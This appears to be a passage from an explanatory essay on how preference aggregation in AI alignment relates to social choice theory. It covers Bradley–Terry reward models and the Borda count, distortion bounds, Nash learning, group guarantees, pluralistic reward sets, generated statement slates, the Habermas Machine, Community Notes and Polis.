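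Futarchy separates what people want from what they believe will happen. In an ordinary referendum, a vote against the pool could mean that a resident dislikes swimming or expects the pool to lose money. But the markets forecast only the chosen index. If the index were total income, traders would correctly approve the policy that gave the richer household 10 per cent more and took 20 per cent from the poorer one. Voters could add terms for poverty, health, noise and parks, but they would have to agree on a weight for each. They would therefore still have to compress their preferences into a single number, though they would do so when defining welfare rather than when choosing a policy.

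The market prices can also be misleading. If the council is likely to build the pool only when the town is prospering, the index may be higher with the pool even if the pool does nothing to raise it. Basing the decision on prices alone reduces this problem, but may not remove it if the prices respond to news about the town.

Trials so far have used much simpler goals than national welfare. MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, compares the price of a token if a proposal passes with its price if the proposal fails. That measure gives no direct weight to anyone who doesn't own the token. In 2025 Optimism, which runs a blockchain network, picked five projects for grants using play-money markets that forecast how much each project would increase the dollar value of assets deposited on the network. The markets forecast far more growth than occurred. The measure was also flawed, because a rise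 in cryptocurrency prices would increase it even if nobody deposited anything new.

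## What does a single reward score keep and lose?

NICE publishes the formula that turns states of health into scores, so patients and drug companies can dispute it. A developer who fits a reward model to annotators' comparisons also decides how to weigh people against each other, but usually doesn't state the rule. The rule is built into the Bradley–Terry fit, and under ideal conditions it is the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century.

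### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose 100 annotators compare three drafts of a wedding speech, one funny, one polite and one rambling. Sixty rank them in that order. The other 40 find the jokes offensive and rank the polite draft first, the rambling one second and the funny one last. The table shows how often each draft wins.

| Draft | Against funny | Against polite | Against rambling | Average |
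|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Polite | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The last column gives the chance that a random annotator prefers a draft to a random rival, which is another form of the Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these results gives the polite draft a score of 1.55, the funny one 1.24 and the rambling one 0. The polite draft comes first, although 60 per cent of annotators like the funny one best. The fitted scores imply that only 42 per cent would pick the funny draft over the polite one.

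The match between the scores and the Borda count is no accident. Write r(y) for the score of response y, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) for the Bradley–Terry curve. Fitting adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the fit, which happens when, for every response y,

average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda count. The right side averages over the same pool of rivals z for every response, so it depends on y only through r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. (Counting each response as tied with itself keeps the pool the same for all of them.)

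The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a separate adjustable score for each response, and pairs of responses drawn independently from the same pool. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought the result into RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024), which studies *hidden context*, or anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is or what standard they had in mind. A model that ignores hidden context has to average over it, and it does so according to the Borda count.

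In the ideal case, training then multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model means a larger k. If the three drafts start out equally likely and k is 1, the trained model writes the polite draft 51 per cent of the time, the funny one 38 per cent and the rambling one 11 per cent. If k is 10, it writes the polite draft about 95 per cent of the time, so a small lead in score nearly eliminates the draft that most people liked best.

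Some would call this a good result, since nobody ranked the polite speech last and 40 people found the funny one offensive. Critics of the Borda count reply that it systematically favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Which side is right depends on how much the 60 would enjoy the jokes and how much the 40 would mind them, which rankings don't record.

A small change in how developers prepare the data can reverse the outcome. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects record only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the size of the majority. Fitting then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. The funny speech wins both of its contests, so it comes first. In this example, discarding the margins determines whether the 60 or the 40 get their way, though a developer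 might think of it as cleaning up noise.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose the model that drafted the speeches had written five versions of the funny one, with the same jokes in a different order. Annotators like the five versions equally and their other preferences are unchanged, but the funny speech now takes the lead. Each funny version wins 53 per cent of its comparisons with the other six drafts, while the polite speech wins 50 per cent. The polite speech led before because it always beat the rambling one, but that matchup is now one of its six comparisons instead of one of two.

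Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in 2025 that standard Bradley–Terry fitting has this weakness in general. They asked for a method in which, if someone adds a response very close to an existing one, the two get nearly equal scores and the scores of all the earlier responses barely change. This should hold however many responses there were to begin with. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

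Their remedy treats each response as a point in a space and gives it a weight. The weight is the chance that a point chosen at random from the space is closer to that response than to any other, so responses in a crowded region share that region's weight. The fit then multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both responses. If the funny, polite and rambling speeches occupy equal regions, each of the five funny versions gets a fifteenth of the total weight, and the polite speech returns to first place.

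The method has a proven guarantee if the space is bounded, preferences change smoothly from one point to the next, and the fit includes a small penalty on large scores. The designer no longer has to spot duplicates, but still has to decide which responses count as similar by choosing the space and the measure of distance. With an embedding that records a text's subject but hardly its tone, the method would treat the funny and polite speeches as near-duplicates, even though the difference between them is what people disagree about.

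### Reversing a unanimous preference

A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, because it can't have a separate score for every possible response. Changing one score therefore changes others. This lets the model score responses that no annotator has seen, but it can also produce a result that any ordinary voting rule would avoid.

Suppose a reward model uses only two features, formality and accuracy, and gives each a weight. Every annotator likes accuracy a little. Sixty per cent strongly like formality, and 40 per cent strongly dislike it.

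| How the first response differs | Comparisons | Prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit more formal | 1,000 | 60% |
| 2 units more formal, 1 unit more accurate | 1,000 | 60% |
| 1 unit more accurate | 20 | 100% |

The best Bradley–Terry fit gives formality a weight of 0.32 and accuracy −0.18. If two responses differ only in accuracy, the model gives the less accurate one a higher score, even though everyone prefers the more accurate one.

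Accuracy gets a negative weight because the model assumes that all annotators share one taste. If one unit of formality wins 60 per cent of annotators, the Bradley–Terry curve implies that two units should win about 69 per cent. The actual share stays at 60 per cent because the people who dislike formality dislike two units even more. Accuracy is the only other feature that could account for the shortfall. The 20 unanimous comparisons are too few to outweigh the other 2,000.

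More balanced data would correct this example but not the general problem. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and others proved that a reversal can happen even when every annotator has compared every pair. Their proof covers reward models that add up weighted features, and a wide family of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended it to more complex reward models. The reversal can't happen if the model can score each response independently, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count.

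Perfect unanimity is rare in practice, and these are existence proofs, so they don't show how often real reward models make the mistake. But they mean a developer can't assume that a reward model will respect a consensus just because the data contains one. A sensible check would be to set aside the comparisons on which annotators agree most strongly and see how the finished model scores them.

### How much average utility a score can lose

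The polite speech might have higher or lower average utility than the funny one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how large the loss can be when a method chooses wrongly. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio also used for voting rules.

In this model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person picks response x over response y with probability σ(β × (utility of x − utility of y)). β measures how closely people's answers follow their utilities. A β of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. With a β of 4.6, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 per cent of the time.

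If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many responses to choose from. This is about 1.08 for a β of 1, 2.34 for 4.6 and 5 for 10. For large β it is close to β/2.

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 4.6, and suppose 18.7 per cent of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always picks A and the majority leans slightly against it, so the effects cancel and every pair of responses splits 50–50. With a hundred responses to choose from, a method could find A only by luck, even though A's average utility is 0.187 and that of each other response is 0.081. Collecting more single answers doesn't help, because they would also split 50–50.

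The bound is still much better than those for rankings, where even the best lottery's distortion grows with the number of options. This bound doesn't, because people's wavering gives some indication of how strongly they feel. As β rises, people waver less, so their answers reveal less about strength of feeling and the possible loss grows without limit.

RLHF doesn't achieve the best possible guarantee. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it puts all probability on the Borda winner. The distortion is then at most the square of the formula above, or about 5.5 when β is 4.6, and the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to β.

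With the penalty, RLHF can do far worse. Again let β be 4.6. Suppose 95 per cent of people value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 5 per cent value B at 1 and the others at 0. A's average utility is 0.19, almost four times B's 0.05, and 68 per cent of people would choose A over B. Now suppose 99 per cent of the comparisons involving A or B are against C. B wins 6.2 per cent of its comparisons, mostly because of the few people who value it highly, while A wins only 5.5 per cent, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting model almost never writes C, the penalty keeps C rare, so the choice is mainly between A and B, and training favours B. In examples of this kind, the loss can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two responses in a pair don't come independently from one pool.

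The proof that the loss can grow exponentially relies on comparing responses unlike those the starting model writes. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report a later, more favourable result by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao for a version of RLHF that caps the fitted scores before training. If both responses in every pair come independently from the starting model, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β for any β of at least 1, the same rate as the best possible method, apart from a constant factor. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' responses can't rely on this guarantee.

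LM Arena ranks chatbots by a similar fit. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked chatbot might therefore give users much less utility on average than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, and the ranking can be very sensitive to how often each pair appears.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A single score per response forces the responses into one order, even if majority preferences form a cycle. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by choosing a mix of responses, in which each response has some probability of being picked. We can compare two mixes by drawing one response from each and having a random annotator pick the better one. A mix is a maximal lottery if no other mix would beat it on average. John von Neumann's work on games guarantees that at least one such mix exists.

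The 23 voters in the opening section's example preferred A to B by 1 vote (12 to 11), B to C by 3 (13 to 10), and C to A by 7 (15 to 8). In a three-way cycle, each option's share of the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Option | Margin between the other two | Share of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 27% |
| B | 7 | 64% |
| C | 1 | 9% |

Against this mix, each option on its own wins exactly as often as it loses. C, the Borda count winner, gets the smallest share. If one response beats every other by a majority, there is no cycle to resolve and the lottery always picks that response.

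*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to a language model. Developers fit a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, without giving each response a separate score. They then train the language model against earlier versions of itself to find behaviour that no other model could beat on average. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the language model close to the starting model.

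Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning exactly attains the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This holds for any starting model, any strength of penalty and any way of choosing pairs, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing. The proof is short. The rivals that Nash learning must hold off include the behaviour with the highest average utility, so people prefer the Nash model's responses to that rival's at least half the time. The Bradley–Terry curve also limits how far a response's chance of winning can exceed what its utility deserves. Drawing one straight line along the steepest part of the curve and another between its ends gives

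win rate − 1/2 ≤ β × (¼ × average utility of Nash model − ℓ × average utility of best rival)

where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Since the left side is at least zero, the best rival's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash model's. For a β of 4.6, that is 2.34.

A method with a better worst case doesn't always give a better result. Suppose the 60 people who liked the funny wedding speech value it at 0.6 and the polite one at 0.5, while the other 40 value the funny speech at 0 and the polite one at 0.5. The polite speech has the higher average utility, 0.5 against 0.36. If annotators never waver, Nash learning always picks the funny speech, because a majority prefers it, and RLHF picks the polite one. If they waver with a β of 4.6, only about 40 per cent of answers favour the funny speech, so Nash learning also has reason to choose the polite one.

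Maximal lotteries also solve only part of the problem of duplicates. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change how the lottery treats the other responses, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original, because even a tiny majority preferring one version to the other can affect the lottery. The weighted fit avoids this sensitivity.

### Guarantees for groups

A high average across all users can hide poor results for some of them. If half of users value only response A and half value only B, every mix of the two has an average utility of 0.5. A system with data on which half each user belongs to can give everyone the response they value and double the average. Chatbots often have this kind of data in users' settings and saved conversations.

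In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues extended the guarantee to groups. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), gives every group the developer names in advance the same bound that Nash learning gives the whole population. The bound compares each group's average utility with what the best single mix for that group would achieve. The developer must also know which of these groups each user belongs to, but each person in the training data still makes only one comparison.

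If groups did not overlap, a developer could simply run Nash learning on each. But a woman of 30 with children belongs to several groups and can receive only one answer. Twenty overlapping groups could form a million combinations, most with hardly any data. GLHF therefore keeps one mix of responses for each group, rather than for each combination, and blends the mixes of all the groups a person belongs to. After the person makes a comparison, it updates those groups' mixes and their influence on the blend. The finished system averages the blends from all rounds of training. The error bound depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, but a group half as large needs about twice as many comparisons in total.

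A group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate if its members share a favourite response that the penalty allows. When group membership is unrelated to what people want, the general bound cannot be improved.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. One group included everyone, and five others were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In the second, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The researchers used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and hid the ratings from each method. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst, where lower is better.

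| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF's procedure without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning raised average utility across all coffee drinkers but lowered it for several groups, so picking at random did better on this measure. The gap between GLHF and the same procedure without groups suggests that most of the gain came from knowing about groups. In the main tests, simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher. The theoretical bound is infinite in that case, so GLHF did far better than its guarantee. GLHF also beat the other trained methods when the simulated choices included Bradley–Terry noise.

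These small tests involved choosing from four or six fixed options, not training a language model. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a separate tenth of the data, and included some whose tastes differed from the average. Groups that a developer picks without first looking at data may be less useful. The bound covers only averages over the listed groups, so a mother who dislikes what other mothers like gets no individual guarantee.

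### One vector for everyone's welfare

All these methods start from comparisons that leave people's utilities partly unknown. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask what a planner could do after estimating each person's preferences separately. They assume that a person's utility from an option is a weighted sum of the option's known features, as in Ge and colleagues' model of single comparisons. A short list of numbers, which they call the system's *impact*, is then enough to calculate how well the system serves each person.

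Suppose a system allocates kidneys using two features, the years of life a patient would gain and the years the patient has waited. Half its decisions are type 1 and half are type 2.

| Decision | Patient X compared with patient Y | System picks X |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Gains 4 more years, has waited 1 year less | Always |
| Type 2 | Gains 2 more years, has waited 3 years less | 25% of the time |

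To find the impact, take the difference between the patients on each feature, multiply it by the chance of picking X minus one half, and average over all decisions. For years gained, that is

½ × (4 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.25)) = 0.75

and for years waited it is

½ × (−1 × 0.5 + (−3) × (−0.25)) = 0.125

On average, the system picks patients who gain 0.75 more years and have waited 0.125 years longer than patients picked by a coin toss. One person's welfare is the sum of these two numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it. With a weight of 1, someone who cares only about years gained gets 0.75, and someone who cares only about waiting gets 0.125. The same two numbers can be used for ten people or ten million. With 20 features, the impact has 20 numbers, however many decisions the system makes.

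A planner can also work backwards, choosing the consequences first and then finding the system that produces them. This is possible because the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and each point inside it corresponds to one setting of the system's own feature weights (ignoring any weights that never affect a decision). Maximising average welfare means choosing the point in the shape that is farthest in the direction of people's average weights.

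This is a strong positive result about compression, but the impact summarises a system's behaviour, not people's preferences. A planner still needs the average weights to find the system with the highest average welfare, and each person's weights to know whom that system would harm.

### Harm floors and honest reports

A planner can add limits to the calculation, such as a floor that ensures no one does worse than under coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best system within such limits also maximises a weighted total of welfare, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Once someone has chosen the floors, the mathematics determines the extra weights. A planner can set floors for groups in the same way.

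If people know how a planner will use their preferences, some may misreport them. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. One family of strategyproof rules treats every decision as a separate vote and counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect, and voting against one's own preference can only hurt the voter. A special case picks a person at random for each decision and follows that person's preference. One fixed system can match this rule's average effect on everyone exactly, or as closely as desired, without the random choice.

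Ordinary RLHF can have the same impact as asking a random annotator to make each decision. This holds if the reward model adds up weighted features, the training comparisons have the same mix of decisions as real use, and the system chooses between two options with the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always taking the higher score. It is then strategyproof if annotators always pick what they prefer, but if they answer less consistently when they care little, an annotator can gain by answering more decisively than they feel.

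A rule that follows a randomly chosen person's preference ignores how much people care. If a few people would lose heavily from a choice that almost everyone else mildly prefers, the rule will usually harm them, and in the worst case it loses nearly all the achievable average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such extreme case in four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, deliveries of donated food, the Moral Machine's dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and the chatbot responses in Community Alignment. People mostly disagreed about how much features mattered in the kidney and food data, and about whether features should count for or against an option in the other two.

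In Community Alignment, some annotators did worse than they would have under coin tosses, whether the system maximised average welfare, used RLHF or followed a random annotator. Setting a floor on each annotator's welfare prevented this by design but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. A small number of people whose floors were hard to meet accounted for the loss.

These harms depend on the weights fitted to each annotator. Eldagla and colleagues, using a smaller sample of the same data and different features, found that personal weights predicted choices no better than shared ones, so some of the apparent conflict may be noise. A Bradley–Terry fit also gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently, so averaging the fitted weights counts these people as if they felt more strongly.

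A weighted sum of features gives every extra year of life the same weight, though the tenth may matter less than the first. A planner can allow for this by adding the square of each feature to the list, and the theory still applies. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested both versions on choices they had held back. They also calculated how much average welfare a planner would lose by using the simple version if the version with squares were correct.

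| Data | People tested | Features | Correct, simple | Correct, with squares | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 77 | 5 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| Donated food | 19 | 7 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.9% |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 20 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.7% |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 | 15 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

In the kidney data, people gave different answers to 6.9 per cent of repeated questions, so no fixed model of a person could predict more than 93.1 per cent of those answers correctly. The version with squares reached 92.5 per cent. The Moral Machine results are only a little better than guessing, so estimates of any one person's welfare there are very uncertain.

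The test covers curved preferences over the listed features, but not features that are missing from the list. The kidney data, for example, record whether a patient cares for elderly relatives but not whether the patient has young children. A system could badly serve someone who thinks children should count, even if its impact on that person, calculated from the recorded features, shows no harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues stress that their guarantees are only as good as the features, and they don't claim that 15 are enough to describe chatbot responses. The guarantees also depend on the planner knowing which decisions the system will face, and they hold only approximately if training changes how a model represents text.

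## Can several scores, statements or principles represent people better than one score?

In the wedding-speech example, 60 annotators ranked the funny draft first, the polite one second and the rambling one last, while the other 40 ranked the polite draft first, the rambling one second and the funny one last. A single score has to put one draft first, so it can't represent both groups. A developer could keep two scores, one for each ranking. Governments and AI developers have also tried short lists of statements and sets of written principles, which can include more than one view.

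### Matching the split among annotators

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a standard for judging a set of scores. Each score has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any two responses, the total weight of the scores that prefer A should equal the share of annotators who prefer A. They call this *pairwise calibration*, and measure departures from it by

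error = average over pairs of (weight preferring A − share of annotators preferring A)²

Two scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the annotators exactly on all three pairs of speeches. The best single score ranks the funny speech first, the polite one second and the rambling one last. If we treat it as a claim that everyone shares this ranking, it is wrong by 40 percentage points on two of the three pairs, so its error is about 0.107.

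Matching a population's preferences exactly might require a very large number of scores, but approximating them well doesn't. Suppose a developer could copy the tastes of k randomly chosen annotators and give each copy equal weight. On a pair where a share p of people prefer A, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 copies, that is at most 0.01, which means a typical error of about ten percentage points or less. As in an opinion poll, this holds whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Halpern and colleagues prove that a squared error of ε never requires more than some fixed multiple of 1/ε scores.

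Nobody can observe an annotator's tastes in full, and finding a set of scores that matches exactly is computationally intractable in general. A practical method fits one score to the annotators' vote shares, then another to the remaining errors, and so on. It was tested on four data sets, one of which used scores from AI models in place of human judgements. On new prompts, two to four scores often had a lower error than any single all-or-nothing score could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six scores. A Bradley–Terry score is a stronger baseline than an all-or-nothing score, because it also predicts a percentage for each pair.

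The method doesn't require records of who gave which answer, so it can't show whether its scores correspond to real groups. Two opposed camps can produce the same pairwise comparisons as a population with evenly spread tastes, so a pair of opposite scores may fit both populations equally well. If tastes are in fact evenly spread, some people's favourite option won't rank first on either score.

Rankings copied from real people can also fail to represent the whole group. In their later work on compressing rankings, Halpern and colleagues give an example with four voters and six options in which no two of the voters' own rankings represent all four proportionally, by any of three standards. Rankings that nobody holds can do better. If preferences are single-peaked, as they might be for a tax rate, a small set of rankings can meet all three standards at once.

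### A mixture, a slate or a personal system

Suppose the developer trains a separate language model on each of the two scores. When a user asks for a speech, the developer can choose a model at random, show an answer from each, or use the model that fits the user's stated taste.

| Method | What the user gets | Chance of getting their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's favourite | Always the funny speech | 60% |
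| Mixture | Funny 60% of the time, polite 40% | 52% |
| Slate | Both speeches | 100% |
| Personal system | The speech that fits their stated taste | 100% if the system has it right |

The mixture gives 60 per cent of users their favourite 60 per cent of the time, and the other 40 per cent theirs 40 per cent of the time, so on average users get their favourite 52 per cent of the time. It reproduces the population's variety but serves the average user slightly worse than always giving the majority's favourite. Halpern and colleagues recommend it for creative work such as stories and images, where giving millions of people similar answers is a problem in itself. They suggest slates for open-ended advice. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer may be better than trying to mirror the population.

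Having several systems to compare can also help people choose an aggregation rule. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a small portfolio of systems that comes close to the best achievable result across a wide range of rules. A regulator could then compare a system that favours the average user with one that favours the worst-off before choosing a rule.

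### The case for personalisation

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a shared model suits hardly anyone. Suppose 60 per cent of users want informal answers, 60 per cent want short ones and 60 per cent want little technical detail, and these preferences are independent of each other. A model that follows the majority on all three will fully suit only 22 per cent of users.

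Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing headlines in a particular author's style. In PRISM-X's live conversations, personal settings added only about 1.5 points out of 100 to what pooled training had achieved. Personalisation probably helps more with imitating someone than with giving them a good answer.

One objection is that satisfying one user's preferences can affect other people. A landlord might like a chatbot that writes threatening letters, but the tenants receive them. Gârbacea therefore proposes letting tone, length and technical level vary freely, requiring safeguards such as user control for value-laden subjects, and keeping factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. This division is sensible, but it still requires collective choice. For example, somebody has to decide for all users whether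 a persuasive political leaflet harms others.

A personal system may also narrow what people see if it learns their opinions and keeps confirming them, so that they may never have a reason to reconsider. Gârbacea replies that many people don't want their opinions constantly confirmed, and that a system could learn this too. Shared models can also narrow debate. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This is a good reason to worry about shared models, but it doesn't show that personal ones would be safer.

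### A few statements for a whole population

A country can't give each citizen a separate abortion law, but its legislators may want to know the main views and how common they are. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write a short slate of statements, which need not include anything a participant wrote. The model also predicts how each participant would rate any statement. With 100 people and five statements, the algorithm works like this:

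1. Find a statement and 20 people such that the least satisfied of the 20 likes the statement as much as possible.
2. Add the statement to the slate and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the people who remain until everyone has a statement.

The resulting slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*. If people rate statements from 0 to 6, for example, there can't be a group of 20 or more who all rate their assigned statements below 5 but would all rate some other statement 5 or above. The same is true at every other rating level.

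To prove this, suppose such a group existed, and consider the moment when the algorithm first set aside one of its members. The whole group was still available, so the algorithm could have chosen the statement that they all rate at 5 or above. The statement it did choose must have been at least as good for its least satisfied supporter, so the member who was set aside rates their own statement at 5 or above, which contradicts the complaint.

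The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, but it assumes that the language model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings without error. It also requires the model to read everyone's opinions, but Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample is enough at each step if views have a limited VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that Qiu applied to packages of decisions. The sample doesn't have to grow with the population.

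In a trial, 100 US residents whose mix of genders and past votes matched the country's spent a median of 26 minutes on a survey about abortion. GPT-4o used their answers to write five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal abortion in cases of special hardship.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one go, without the algorithm. The researchers also looked for groups who could complain that the other slate had a better statement for them. The largest such group had five people for the algorithm's slate and nine for the simpler one, both below the 20 needed for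 a violation. The language model therefore seems to account for most of the result, and the algorithm's six-person lead could be due to chance.

The method depends on predicting people's views. GPT-4o's predictions of participants' ratings it had not been shown were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models predict people's views poorly, especially on contested topics, where the method would be most useful. The participants here were asked about abortion, which is contested, but they had written far more than most surveys collect. Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants vote on the finished slate and on each other's statements, and the organisers reject the slate if a large enough group has a justified complaint.

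Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, prove a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limit the total number of words. If nine in ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, a slate of two equally long statements would mislead readers, so their method gives the majority view nine-tenths of the space. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies proportional representation when a chatbot answers, whereas most earlier work aggregated preferences before release.

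### The Habermas Machine

A slate keeps disagreements visible, but a group that has to act together may prefer one statement that most of its members can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that writes such statements. It is called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his work on public debate.

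In the experiments, about five people each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule that keeps very similar drafts from splitting the vote then picked the leading drafts. Participants ranked these drafts and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new versions that took the criticisms into account.

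The study had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and asked one member of each to write a statement, with a generous bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

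In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might simply have valued a statement more after working on it. To test this, the researchers asked 245 more people to write criticisms, then showed them some revisions that used the criticisms and some that didn't. The groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used their criticisms.

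Groups were also less divided after using the system, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions directly. The process therefore changes the preferences it summarises, which is welcome if people learned from each other but would be a problem if they moved towards whatever the system wrote. Tessler and colleagues found that bias in the AI didn't account for the shifts.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first group statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority views more than their share. Some people would call that fair, since minorities have more to lose from a group statement. But the extra weight came from the system's training, not from a rule that participants had agreed on. A different voting rule could adjust the balance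 openly.

The experiments tested small groups, so they don't show that one statement could satisfy a country. The system also doesn't teach people about the subject. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for participants who are already informed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think debate should be organised around reaching consensus. A statement can also win wide approval by leaving out the point in dispute, and a minister who read only that statement would not know the dispute existed.

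### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes lets users of X add short notes to posts they think are misleading. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An average rating would favour whichever political side had more raters, so X fits a formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

μ is a general baseline, and iᵤ is higher for users who rate generously. fᵤ is the user's position on a divide that the system infers from past ratings, which in the United States resembles left against right. fₙ shows how strongly the note appeals to one end of that divide. iₙ is the note's own term, meaning the support that remains after the formula has accounted for everything else. In the published version of the basic model, a note generally needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear as helpful.

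In this simplified example, 80 of the 100 raters are left-wing. Left-wing raters have an fᵤ of 1 and right-wing raters have an fᵤ of −1. No rater is especially generous, and μ is 0.2.

| | Left finds it helpful | Right finds it helpful | Average rating | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.45 |

Note A has the higher average, but most of its support comes from one side. The formula attributes that support to fᵤ × fₙ. X counts only the note's own term, iₙ, to exclude such one-sided support, so only note B passes the threshold. The fitting procedure also penalises large values of iₙ much more heavily than large values of fₙ, so it attributes ratings to the political divide whenever it can.

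The rule is hard for one side to dominate, but it can suppress accurate notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections in 2024 with user-written notes that the group judged accurate. On 209 of the posts, X wasn't showing these notes to all users. A true note can fail because one side dislikes it, or because too few people from that side rate it. A note can also pass with support from left and right despite objections from a religious minority with members on both sides, because the basic model represents only one divide.

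### Polis and its groups

Polis applies a similar idea to online policy discussions. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but can't reply to them. Boehmer and colleagues note that Taiwan, Australia and other countries have used Polis for national policymaking.

The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person. It uses principal component analysis to place people on a two-dimensional map, then sorts them into a few groups that tend to vote alike. To find statements with support across groups, it multiplies the groups' chances of agreeing:

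score = chance in group 1 × chance in group 2 × …

It estimates each chance as (number who agreed + 1)/(number who voted + 2), so that a handful of votes can't produce a score of 0 or 1.

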